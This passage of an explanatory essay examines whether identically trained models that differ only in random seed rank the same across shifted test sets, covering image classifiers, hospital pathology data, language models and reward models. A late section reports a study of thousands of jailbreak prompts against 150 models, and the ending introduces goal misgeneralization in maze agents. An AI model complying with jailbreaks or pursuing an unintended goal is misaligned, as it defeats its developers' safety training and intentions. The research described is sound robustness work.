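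Randomly shuffling the scores among the 50 ResNets would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.22 about one time in eight. Among the 30 BiT models, shuffling would reach 0.47 less than one time in a hundred. The BiT correlation therefore looks real, but this method assumes that any model's score could equally well have belonged to any other model. That is reasonable for the ResNets, which differ only in seed, but doubtful for the BiT models, which have three types of starting weights. For example, if the ten models with Gaussian starting weights were slightly worse on both tests, the correlation would be positive even if the scores were unrelated across seeds within each group. Shuffling scores only within each group of ten would remove this problem.

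Even if the correlation of 0.47 is accurate, it is of limited use to a developer. A BiT model that scores one standard deviation (about 0.1 points) above average on ordinary images would, on average, score only about 0.2 points above average on ObjectNet.

The models score nearly the same on ObjectNet, but they get different photographs right. Two models from the same set gave different labels to a much larger share of ObjectNet images than of ordinary ones.

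### One thousand ResNet-18s

With only 50 models, it is hard to tell a correlation of 0.1 from zero. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, that differed only in their seeds. They averaged 71.0% on ImageNet.

He scored every model on the ordinary test and four other sets. ImageNet-V2 is a later attempt to collect 10,000 new images in the same way as the originals, so it's meant to involve no shift. The other three, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, are deliberately different. ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as paintings, cartoons, toys and embroidery, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.

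The seed spreads below are Jordan's estimates after removing the chance variation that comes from using a finite number of test images.

| Test set | Kind of image | Estimated true seed spread, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New ordinary photographs | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions | 0.181 |
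| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 0.257 |

The seeds hardly differ on ordinary photographs and differ more, though still only slightly, on each of the shifted sets. Jordan calculates that 50 runs will, on average, include a pair more than 1 point apart on ImageNet-Sketch. By the same reasoning, the gap on pixelated images was about 11 points. Severe corruption therefore seems to separate seeds far more than drawings or odd angles do, although the two studies used different networks.

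Jordan correlated the models' scores for each of the ten pairs of the five test sets. He reports R², the square of the Pearson correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other explains. R² was below 0.01 in nine of the ten pairs, so those correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. For ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, R² was 0.001. If that correlation is positive, a developer who picked the better of two seeds on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch would have about a 51% chance of also picking the better one on ObjectNet.

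The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with an R² of 0.14. At that correlation, about 0.37, the seed that does better on one set has a 62% chance of doing better on the other. Jordan looked through the images and found many sketch-like ones in both sets, which he thinks explains the correlation. That is plausible and would be easy to check by removing those images from ImageNet-R and recalculating the correlation.

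Three of the nine weak correlations were statistically significant: ImageNet with ImageNet-R, ImageNet with ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-V2 with ObjectNet. With 1,000 models, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough to reach significance at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one such result in twenty pairs, so at least some of the three are probably real. None is large enough to help pick a seed.

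ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 are not on that list, even though they're supposed to contain the same kind of photograph. As suggested for the length test, this is likely because the seeds barely differ in true accuracy, so their order on each set is mostly luck. Luck is a weaker explanation for the lack of correlation between ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, because the true spread on both is several times larger. Luck with particular images still lowers the measured correlation there, but it's probably not the only cause, because ImageNet-R has about the same spread as ObjectNet and does correlate with ImageNet-Sketch.

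Jordan's much larger experiment also suggests that the ObjectNet correlation of 0.22 for ResNet-50 was mostly chance, unless ResNet-50 differs from ResNet-18 in this respect. He found no significant correlation between ObjectNet accuracy and ordinary accuracy, which puts the correlation within about 0.06 of zero. The earlier result is compatible with correlations from about −0.06 to 0.47, so the two results do not contradict each other.

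These findings apply to copies of one model that differ only in random seed. Across models of different designs, ordinary accuracy is a much better guide to accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between the two on variants of ImageNet and several other image tasks.

### Newer image models

Many image classifiers newer than ResNets, which date from 2015, are vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process them much as a language model processes words. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports results for two of them after fine-tuning with three seeds. For ViT-B, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 points on ordinary ImageNet, 0.7 on ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers), 0.6 on ObjectNet and 0.1 on ImageNet-Sketch. For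 DeiT-B, it was between 0.2 and 0.3 on all four sets.

These figures weakly suggest that the extra spread on shifted images is not universal. Each seed also selected a different 500 classes for fine-tuning, so the models had different training data. Three seeds are also too few for studying rankings, because they have only six possible orders and two unrelated tests would produce the same order one time in six.

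Papers also often average results over several shifted test sets, which makes this question harder to answer. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) proposes a method for fine-tuning CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. The method reaches 82.9% on ImageNet and beats a rival, WiSE-FT, by an average of 0.2 points across several shifted sets. An average is a sensible way to compare methods, but it can't show whether the same fine-tuned model is best on each set. The 0.2-point gap is also about the size of the true seed spread on a single shifted set in Jordan's experiment, though fine-tuned CLIP models may not vary as much as ResNet-18s trained from scratch, because they share their pretrained weights.

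Averaging can also make seeds look more alike than they are. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned several chest X-ray models with three new seeds each and reports the spread across seeds in AUROC averaged over five tests. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random positive case above a random negative one. Two of the models had a spread of at most 0.001, which the paper describes as essentially seed-invariant, while another, CheXWorld, had 0.014. But if five tests have equal spreads and the seeds' scores vary independently from test to test, the spread of the average is smaller than that of each test by a factor of √5, about 2.2. A small spread in the average can therefore hide larger differences between seeds on individual tests, and much larger ones if seeds that do better on one test do worse on another.

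The largest seed effects in recent work on images come from a different kind of score, certified local robustness, which measures how often one can prove that no sufficiently small change to an input would change the model's answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten seeds, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. The paper compares this with a study by David Picard, in which ordinary ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across 50 ResNet-50s, the same as in D'Amour's experiment.

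The paper also checks whether seeds with high certified robustness on one test set have it on another. The correlation was 0.963 in one case and 0.455 in another, compared with the 0.031 it quotes from Jordan for ordinary accuracy. It concludes that one can't rely on certified robustness carrying over between test sets. That may be too pessimistic, because with ten seeds a correlation of 0.455 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8, which leaves the strength of the relationship largely unknown. The 0.963 correlation is strong even allowing for the small number of seeds. It makes sense that seeds would be easier to rank repeatably on certified robustness, where they differ by tens of points, than on ordinary accuracy, where they differ by a fraction of a point.

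Both samples were tested for the same property, though, so comparing them is more like comparing the two antonym tests than comparing blur with contrast. Their agreement shows that a seed's advantage can be large and repeatable, but not that it extends to a different kind of change in the image. In the ResNet experiments, a seed's advantage on one kind of change mostly did not extend to others.

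## Does a seed that works at one hospital work at another?

Each corruption in ImageNet-C changes a photograph in one known way, but hospitals differ in many ways at once. They use different scanners, prepare samples differently and treat different patients. A medical model often has to work at hospitals that supplied none of its training data, so a developer with labelled data from one new hospital would like to know whether the seed that does best there will also do best at the next.

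### Tumour detection at five Dutch hospitals

When surgeons remove lymph nodes from a patient with breast cancer, a pathologist examines thin slices of the tissue under a microscope to look for tumour cells. The slices are nearly colourless, so the laboratory first stains them with two dyes, one that turns cell nuclei blue-purple and one that turns most other tissue pink. The shades vary between laboratories.

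Camelyon17 is a collection of scanned slides from five hospitals in the Netherlands. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes it as one of ten benchmarks for shifts that occur in practice. The *WILDS* version consists of 96-by-96-pixel patches of the slides, and the model classifies each patch by whether its centre contains any tumour.

| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
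|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| Ordinary test | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation hospital | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test hospital | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50%. The ordinary test is easy because its patches come from the same slides that the model trained on. The test hospital is deliberately hard. According to *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), its patches were the most visually distinctive of the five hospitals. Koh and colleagues cite earlier research on similar slides, which found that staining was the main difference between hospitals. A model that treats a certain shade of purple as a sign of tumour could therefore do well on the ordinary test and badly at other hospitals.

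### Ten seeds and two ways of stopping

For most of the ten benchmarks, Koh and colleagues trained three models that differed only in seed. For Camelyon17, they trained ten models because the results varied so much between seeds. These were DenseNet-121 networks, image classifiers from about the same period as ResNet-50. The table gives accuracies in per cent and seed spreads in percentage points.

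| Test data | Mean accuracy | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2 | 5.2 |
| Validation hospital | 84.9 | 3.1 |
| Test hospital | 70.3 | 6.4 |

With a spread of 6.4 points, the best and worst of ten seeds typically differ by about 20 points at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models more consistent across hospitals or other groups. These had lower averages at the test hospital and slightly larger spreads, between 7.3 and 8.1 points.

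The 5.2 points on the ordinary test look odd, since identically trained models are supposed to score almost equally there. The cause seems to be how Koh and colleagues decided when to stop training. They kept the model from whichever epoch (one pass through the training data) did best at the validation hospital, and they chose settings such as the learning rate the same way. They also report results when the choice is based on patches from the training hospitals instead. Seed spreads are in brackets.

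| Data used to choose the epoch and settings | Training hospitals | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Validation hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Training hospitals | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) |

In the second row, the ordinary scores are almost identical, and the spread at the test hospital is about fifty times larger. This shows the spread claim as clearly as any of the language or image results. The ordinary scores in the first row are uneven, probably because some seeds scored best at the validation hospital at an epoch when they were still mediocre at the training hospitals.

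Koh and colleagues were more cautious about the benchmark as a whole, and asked when underspecification is really a problem. Leaving out two datasets scored on small subgroups, they found an average spread of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on ordinary data. For Camelyon17, at least, the spreads on shifted and ordinary data are similar only because of how the team chose the epoch and settings.

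### Does the validation hospital predict the test hospital?

A mean and a standard deviation for each hospital can't show whether the ten seeds come in the same order at both.

One more number would be enough to find the correlation. Suppose someone averaged each seed's accuracy at the validation and test hospitals, then calculated the spread of those ten averages. With spreads of 3.1 and 6.4 points and a correlation of r between the hospitals,

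(spread of the averages)² = (3.1² + 6.4² + 2 × r × 3.1 × 6.4) / 4.

The spread of the averages would be about 4.8 points if r were 1, 3.6 points if it were 0 and 1.7 points if it were −1. The calculation would need no new training, because the ten models already exist and other researchers have reused them.

The comparison of stopping methods provides some indirect evidence that what helps at one unfamiliar hospital tends to help at another. Choosing the epoch and settings at the validation hospital gave 70.3% at the test hospital, while choosing them at the training hospitals gave 65.8%. But with ten seeds in each group, the 4.5-point gain has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the groups are independent, so it could easily be partly luck.

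The gain also comes from choosing between epochs and settings. As with the language model checkpoints, agreement on that choice may not carry over to choosing between fully trained models that differ only in seed.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) used a DenseNet-121 trained by much the same recipe. The model scored 96.6% on the ordinary test, 78.7% at the validation hospital and 67.3% at the test hospital. The hospitals' order of difficulty is the same as before, but one model can't show whether seeds keep their ranking.

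### Equal scores at familiar hospitals, very unequal scores at a new one

Miller and colleagues trained 461 models on Camelyon17, with many network designs and seeds. It was one of the few datasets where they did not find a close relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Models that scored 95% on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the test hospital.

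This 45-point range reflects differences between designs as well as seeds. Miller and colleagues also averaged each design over ten training runs, and the averages still varied widely. Averaging ten independent runs divides the seed spread by √10, or about 3.2, so a spread of 6.4 points would fall to about 2. Most of the variation among the averages must therefore come from the designs.

They looked into several possible reasons for the weak relation. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen it. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, greatly reduced the variation at the test hospital but did not remove it. This would fit the staining explanation if the alterations included colour changes, because a model trained on the same tissue in many shades can't rely on any one shade.

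Another possibility is that the patches are too alike. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so a model that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge many others. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, by making several altered copies of each image in a small set. Filling the test set with these copies increased the variation in shifted accuracy much more than filling the training set with them.

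A standard formula from survey sampling gives an idea of how much this could matter. If each slide supplies m patches, and the model's results on two patches from the same slide have a correlation of c, then N patches are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent ones. The test hospital has 85,054 patches from ten slides, or about 8,500 per slide. If c were only 0.1, they would be worth about 100 independent patches. The standard error of a model's accuracy would then be about 4.6 points, compared with 0.16 points if every patch were independent.

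The value of 0.1 is invented, and the calculation overstates the effect on rankings because a slide that is hard for every seed lowers all their scores without changing their order. Only errors specific to a seed affect the ranking. Still, 4.6 points is not far below the seed spread of 6.4. A seed that comes first at the test hospital may happen to suit those ten slides, and another seed might come first on ten other slides from the same hospital.

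Anyone with the models could check this by ranking the seeds on five of the slides and again on the other five. The two rankings would serve the same purpose as the matched and mismatched language tests. If they disagreed, we would also expect rankings from two hospitals to disagree, and that disagreement would be little evidence of a difference between the hospitals.

### How longer training affects familiar and new hospitals

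*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reused the ten DenseNets from the WILDS benchmark. Most of each network turns a patch into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer combines them into a decision. Teney and colleagues kept the features fixed and retrained only the final layer from random weights, using ten new seeds for each network. They saved the result after each of ten epochs, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models.

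The ten original networks had similar accuracy on the ordinary test but differed at the test hospital, as Koh and colleagues had found. Changing the seed of the final layer within any one network made little difference, as expected, because the training loss of a single linear layer has no separate local minima where different starting weights could end up. On Camelyon17, the differences between seeds seem to come mainly from the features each network learned during its original training.

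The number of epochs mattered more. In nearly all ten networks, accuracy was slightly higher on the ordinary test but lower at the test hospital when the final layer was trained for more epochs. Scores on the ordinary test varied so little that for some networks the trend is visible only in an enlarged plot.

This inverse correlation holds mainly between epochs of one network. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together, the inverse trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the models had almost the same ordinary accuracy but widely varying accuracy at the test hospital. A developer choosing between finished models that differ only in seed therefore can't use the ordinary score to predict which will do better at another hospital.

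To cover a wider range of models, Teney and colleagues also trained final layers in groups of 24, with a penalty for layers that relied on the same features. The total loss was

L = classification loss + 10 × (sum over all pairs of layers of gᵢ · gⱼ),

where gᵢ shows how layer i's highest output responds to a small change in each feature, and the dot product is large when two layers respond alike. Among these more varied models, accuracy at the test hospital first rose with ordinary accuracy and then fell.

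Their explanation is that some features predict the answer well in the training data and badly elsewhere. They prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature lowers the error on the training distribution but raises it on the new one if the feature changes enough.

Suppose a model has to predict y = r + e. It can see r, a reliable feature, but not e, which has a variance of 1. It can also see a colour feature s, which equals y plus noise. The variance of this noise, v, depends on the hospital. The model predicts r + w × (s − r), where w is how much it relies on the colour. Its mean squared error is

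(1 − w)² + v × w².

| Reliance on colour (w) | Error at training hospitals (v = 0.25) | Error at hospital A (v = 1) | Error at hospital B (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 |

If training gradually moves w from 0 to 0.8, the error at the training hospitals falls throughout. The error at hospital B falls until w reaches 0.2 and then rises, so the best model for B comes from early in training, when the model uses the colour only a little.

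Some pairs of models also rank differently at the two new hospitals. A model with w = 0.5 does better than one with w = 0.2 at hospital A but worse at hospital B, though it does better than one with w = 0.8 at both. The point at which training stopped can therefore affect whether a group of models ranks the same way at two hospitals. This matters for the first set of WILDS results, where runs with different seeds may have stopped at quite different epochs.

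In this example, fully trained models would all end at w = 0.8 whatever their seed, so it doesn't explain why fully trained models differ. For them to differ, the training data must leave something undetermined, as the daytime taxi receipt did with the night surcharge.

Teney and colleagues made the same plots for the validation hospital, so the two sets of plots contain most of the information needed to compare the networks' rankings at the two hospitals. The paper reports no correlation between the hospitals because its subject was the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

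They found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets. One of the five was medical. The task was to predict from hospital records whether a patient would soon be readmitted, and the test records came from a different period. On this dataset, ordinary and shifted accuracy mostly rose together across training methods, so higher ordinary accuracy doesn't always come with lower accuracy on new data for a medical model. These experiments varied the training method and the number of epochs as well as the seed, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed.

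### A new camera, different skin types and altered health records

In one of three medical experiments, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. The models differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The training data included no images from one type of camera, and the models' scores varied more on images from that type than on images from the types used in training.

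The extra variation was 2.47 times its standard error (z = 2.47). If the new camera had no effect on the spread, an excess at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). This is fairly convincing evidence that the spread is larger with the new camera.

D'Amour and colleagues also compared the calibration of two of the models. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the disease. A calibration curve plots the predicted risk against the share of patients who have the disease. The two models' curves were nearly the same for familiar cameras but clearly different for the new camera.

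This matters in a clinic that refers every patient above a fixed risk, because the choice of seed would change how many patients it refers. One seed could also have the best AUROC and another the best calibration on the same photographs. Halving all of a model's probabilities, for example, would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order of risk.

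The retinal experiment has only one unfamiliar camera, so it can't properly test the ranking claim. It can show whether the ranking on familiar cameras carries over to the new one, but it would need a second new camera to show whether a seed that performs well on one new camera also performs well on another.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten models that identified skin conditions from photographs, and scored them separately by skin type. The usual scale runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. Scores on small groups of patients vary even when the models are equally good. The differences between seeds were larger than this variation would explain only for type IV (p = 0.03).

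That is weak evidence, because if they tested four or more skin types separately, at least one would have a p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance more than 10% of the time. For the other types, the observed differences between seeds could be mostly sampling noise. A low correlation between two of those types would then mean little, as with the length test for language models.

The health-record experiment used 15 models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. There were five seeds for each of three types of network, so some models differed in more than their seed. The stress tests changed the recorded time of day and removed some laboratory results. These data reflect a hospital's routines as well as the patient's condition.

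As with the three groups of BiT models, this makes a correlation across all 15 hard to interpret. Suppose the three network types average 80, 85 and 90 on each of two tests, and seeds of the same type vary by 1 point, independently on each test. The correlation across all 15 models would be about 0.94, even though within each type a seed's score on one test doesn't predict its score on the other. Subtracting each type's average from its five models' scores would fix this, but five seeds per type leave very little data.

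The three experiments support the spread claim to different degrees, and the retinal result is the strongest evidence from seeds alone. As in the language experiments, ten models are too few to establish that medical stress tests rank seeds differently.

### Several sites but few seeds in recent studies

Some newer medical models vary much less between seeds. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on CT scans of the liver. With the paper's own method, accuracy averaged 66.5% on the internal test and 52.2% on the external one, with seed spreads of 0.35 and 0.47 points. The external spread is less than a tenth of the spread at Camelyon17's test hospital. The three other methods compared had external spreads of about 0.5 to 1.1 points.

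Accuracy can drop a lot on outside data without varying much between seeds. Here, it dropped by about 14 points whichever seed was used. If that holds more widely, the ranking of the seeds would matter little, though three runs are too few to rule out an occasional bad seed.

The spread also depends on the model and the score. *MVC-Bench* (2026) measured calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, for medical image models with three seeds each. Several models had a low seed spread. One based on MedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and text, had a spread of 2.49, and another based on the MaPLe method had a spread of 1.45. A spread measured on one pretrained model may not apply to another, even for the same kind of medical task.

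Small spreads still matter when the difference between two methods is also small. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons of medical-imaging methods and found that seed variability of only about 1% substantially increased the evidence needed to claim that one method was better than another. They compared methods, but the same difficulty affects the choice between seeds, whose differences may be even smaller.

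A study can check whether seeds keep their ranking at outside hospitals only if it tests all of them there. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) trained classifiers of retinal photographs with three seeds. The spread in accuracy across seeds on the internal test was between 0.2 and 0.7 points. That test had 656 images, so a model with 91% accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of images alone, and the order of the three seeds there means little. The study tested only the models from seed 42 on the external datasets, so its results don't show whether either of the other two seeds would have done better on them.

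## Does the pattern hold for larger language models and for reinforcement-learning agents?

The medical experiments trained at most 15 models each, and D'Amour's language experiments used only five BERT pretraining runs, too few to show the effect of the pretraining seed alone. Later studies used more pretraining runs, or tested larger models and reinforcement-learning agents. Most measured how much seeds differ, but very few checked whether two tests rank the seeds similarly.

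### Twenty-five pretrainings of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT with 25 seeds and fine-tuned each result five times per task.

On ordinary MNLI pairs, two models gave the same answer 93.6% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 90.1% if they did not. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Accuracy on those HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

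The other stress test was Winogender, a pronoun test like the one in D'Amour's experiments, with sentences about 60 occupations. Its bias score is the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation. Accuracy varied little across pretraining seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

Most of that variation comes from the pretraining seed rather than from fine-tuning. Sellam and colleagues averaged the five fine-tuning runs for each pretraining seed, and these averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they instead averaged random groups of five runs, drawn without regard to pretraining, the standard deviation was only 0.05.

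The same 25 pretrained models have scores on two different stress tests, but the paper doesn't report the correlation between them. Anyone could calculate it, because the pretrained models are public. Each test needed its own fine-tuning, so the correlation would apply to the pretrained models and not to the fine-tuned ones. With only 25 pairs of scores, it would have to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant.

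### Four tasks and ten seeds at each size

Language models that generate text can be tested on many tasks without fine-tuning, so the same model has a score on each one. Van der Wal and colleagues tested their models, ten seeds at each of five sizes, on eight multiple-choice tasks. On four of the tasks, the models did no better than guessing. The other four covered easy science questions, a second set of science questions, everyday physical reasoning, and predicting the last word of a passage. These aren't stress tests in the strict sense, since none is an altered version of an ordinary test, but they test different abilities.

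The paper gives no correlations between tasks. It does give a number from which we can work out their average. For each model size, van der Wal and colleagues rescaled each task's accuracies across the ten seeds to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged each seed's four results. If the average correlation between tasks is r, the variance of these averages is

(1 + 3r) / 4.

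| Weights | Published variance | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 31 million | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 70 million | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 160 million | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 410 million | 0.98 | 0.97 |

If the tasks ranked the seeds independently, the variance would be about 0.25, and with ten seeds it would reach 0.58 only about 1% of the time. A seed that does well on one of these tasks therefore tends to do well on the others, which goes against the ranking claim.

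The value of 0.97 is probably due to two bad runs. Seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model had spikes in their training loss, and they were the only seeds at any size to score more than two standard deviations from the mean on a task. A run that goes wrong is likely to produce a model that is bad at everything, and a developer would notice that without a stress test.

The smaller models had no such outliers, so their agreement is harder to dismiss. But most of them lost accuracy late in training. If some seeds lost more than others, all four of their scores would fall together, much as scores rise together across checkpoints when a model improves. These seeds may therefore have differed in general quality, while the ranking claim is about models that are equally good on ordinary data.

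Even so, their individual answers differed a lot. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores on three tests of gender associations also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation reflects unreliable tests, some of which are small or have poor questions, more than real differences in bias.

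### Equal scores with different answers after fine-tuning

The published version of *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* covers ten fine-tuning seeds for each of two models, RoBERTa-large and the newer Llama3.2-3B, which has 3.2 billion weights. Besides the seed spread, it reports *consistency*, the share of test examples on which two seeds give the same answer, and *correct-consistency*, the share that both get right. Both are averaged over the 45 possible pairs of seeds. The table gives the spread in points and all other figures in per cent.

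| Task | Model | Mean accuracy | Seed spread | Consistency | Correct-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions | RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 0.06 | 95.6 | 89.8 |
| Duplicate questions | Llama3.2-3B | 89.4 | 0.09 | 96.6 | 87.7 |
| Word meaning in context | RoBERTa-large | 68.6 | 2.8 | 80.4 | 58.8 |
| Word meaning in context | Llama3.2-3B | 68.7 | 1.6 | 85.9 | 61.6 |
| Entailment (SuperGLUE) | RoBERTa-large | 72.9 | 16.7 | 70.1 | 64.6 |
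| Entailment (SuperGLUE) | Llama3.2-3B | 68.7 | 2.8 | 71.7 | 54.5 |

The paper calls its measure of spread a variance, but the formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation. The 18.2 that an earlier version gave for this entailment task is therefore probably a standard deviation of 18.2 points, not the 4.3 points mentioned above. A spread that large suggests some runs failed outright, as some of Dodge's BERT runs did.

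Llama3.2-3B had a much smaller spread across seeds on most tasks, probably because it was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (about 2.3 million here) and leaves the rest unchanged. But its answers still differed between seeds on 28% of the entailment examples. This disagreement makes reversed rankings possible, because a stress test may happen to consist of examples that suit one seed. It doesn't show that rankings do reverse, because the model was again fine-tuned separately for each task.

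Even fewer studies have compared seeds on the habits that a chatbot picks up from its training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated instruction tuning (the stage that teaches a model to follow requests) with three seeds and measured how much the results varied on tests of cognitive biases. Three seeds are too few to compare rankings across tests.

### Reward models that pick different winners

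A reward model scores a chatbot's possible responses by how much people would like them, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks. For each task and size, the 25 resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

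The shift here arises because developers use a reward model to find the responses it scores highest, which can be unlike the responses it was trained on. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time on two of the tasks, summarising posts and giving helpful replies. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often. Agreement fell further when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarising model to maximise one reward model's scores.

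The rank correlation used to measure that agreement compares two models across responses. Checking whether models keep their ranking requires a correlation between two tests across models, which can give a different result. For example, if one reward model errs on 10% of the examples in every test and another errs on 20%, the first ranks higher on every test, even if the two models disagree on many responses.

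Raw scores are even harder to interpret. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on top of one frozen language model and scored them on four collections of examples: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The variance of the ten scores for one response was between 3 and 14. The paper shows that this variance does not come only from models adding different constants to every score for a prompt, which wouldn't change which response wins. But doubling every score would also increase the variance without changing the winner, so we can't determine from these figures how often the ten models would choose differently.

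### Seeds and refusals

The most thorough study of safety training also has to account for a kind of randomness that the BERT tests did not have. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software draws one at random, so the same trained model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Larsen (2026) found that such decisions flipped on about a quarter of prompts when only the sampling seed or the temperature, a setting for how random the draws are, changed. Trying another sampling seed only requires another response from the same model, without the training run that another training seed requires. An evaluator who takes a single response from each of two models can easily mistake sampling variation for an effect of the training seed.

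Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested 150 models with 1 billion weights each. They used 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset and two seeds for the later safety training. They tested the models on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer a request it should refuse, and took 20 responses per prompt from every model. If a model complies with a prompt half the time, the standard error of its measured compliance rate is 11 percentage points with 20 responses, compared with 50 with one. They corrected their correlations for the remaining noise.

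For each pair of models, they correlated the rates at which the prompts succeeded:

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Safety-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and dataset | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining on the same data had about five times as much effect on which jailbreaks worked as switching to another dataset did. But datasets accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall success rate, pretraining runs for 32% and safety-training seeds for 19%, though all three estimates have wide margins of error.

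The scores came from an automatic judge that missed many refusals. It put the average success rate at 53%, but a check by hand found 28%. Human labels for four of the models still showed more agreement between models with the same pretraining, so the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the main result.

Chang and colleagues also ranked 91 types of attack on each model. The most effective type stayed the same in 67% of pairs when only the safety-training seed changed, but in 27% when the pretraining seed changed. This ranks the attacks on each model rather than the models under each attack. For example, attacks A and B might succeed 60% and 50% of the time on one seed, and 40% and 45% on another. The most effective attack differs between the seeds, but the first seed is more vulnerable to both attacks.

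We can get a rough idea of the cross-test correlation by treating each prompt as a tiny test. A model's overall success rate typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for its dataset. On a single prompt the differences must be larger, because a correlation of 0.811 leaves about 19% of the variance between prompts specific to each model. If success rates vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points (an assumed value), the specific part has one of 30 × √0.19, or about 13 points. The average correlation between two prompts, across models trained on the same data, is then about

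3.4² / (3.4² + 13²) = 0.06.

Assuming 20 or 40 points instead gives 0.13 or 0.04. A seed's resistance to one prompt would therefore barely predict its resistance to another chosen at random. But one prompt is a very narrow test, and results on larger groups of similar prompts might correlate much more strongly, as they did for the lexical overlap constructions in HANS. Chang and colleagues have published the judge's label for every prompt, so others could calculate how resistance to whole types of attack correlates across seeds.

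One pretraining run was repeated twice with its original seed, on different hardware. After safety training, models from runs with the same seed correlated at 0.844 on average, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds and far below the 0.985 for models that shared one pretrained model. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow during a long training run. A developer who finds a good model needs to keep its weights, because reusing the seed may not reproduce it.

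### Maze agents that follow colour or shape

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to reach a line of a particular colour in small mazes. Each agent's seed determined its starting weights and training mazes.

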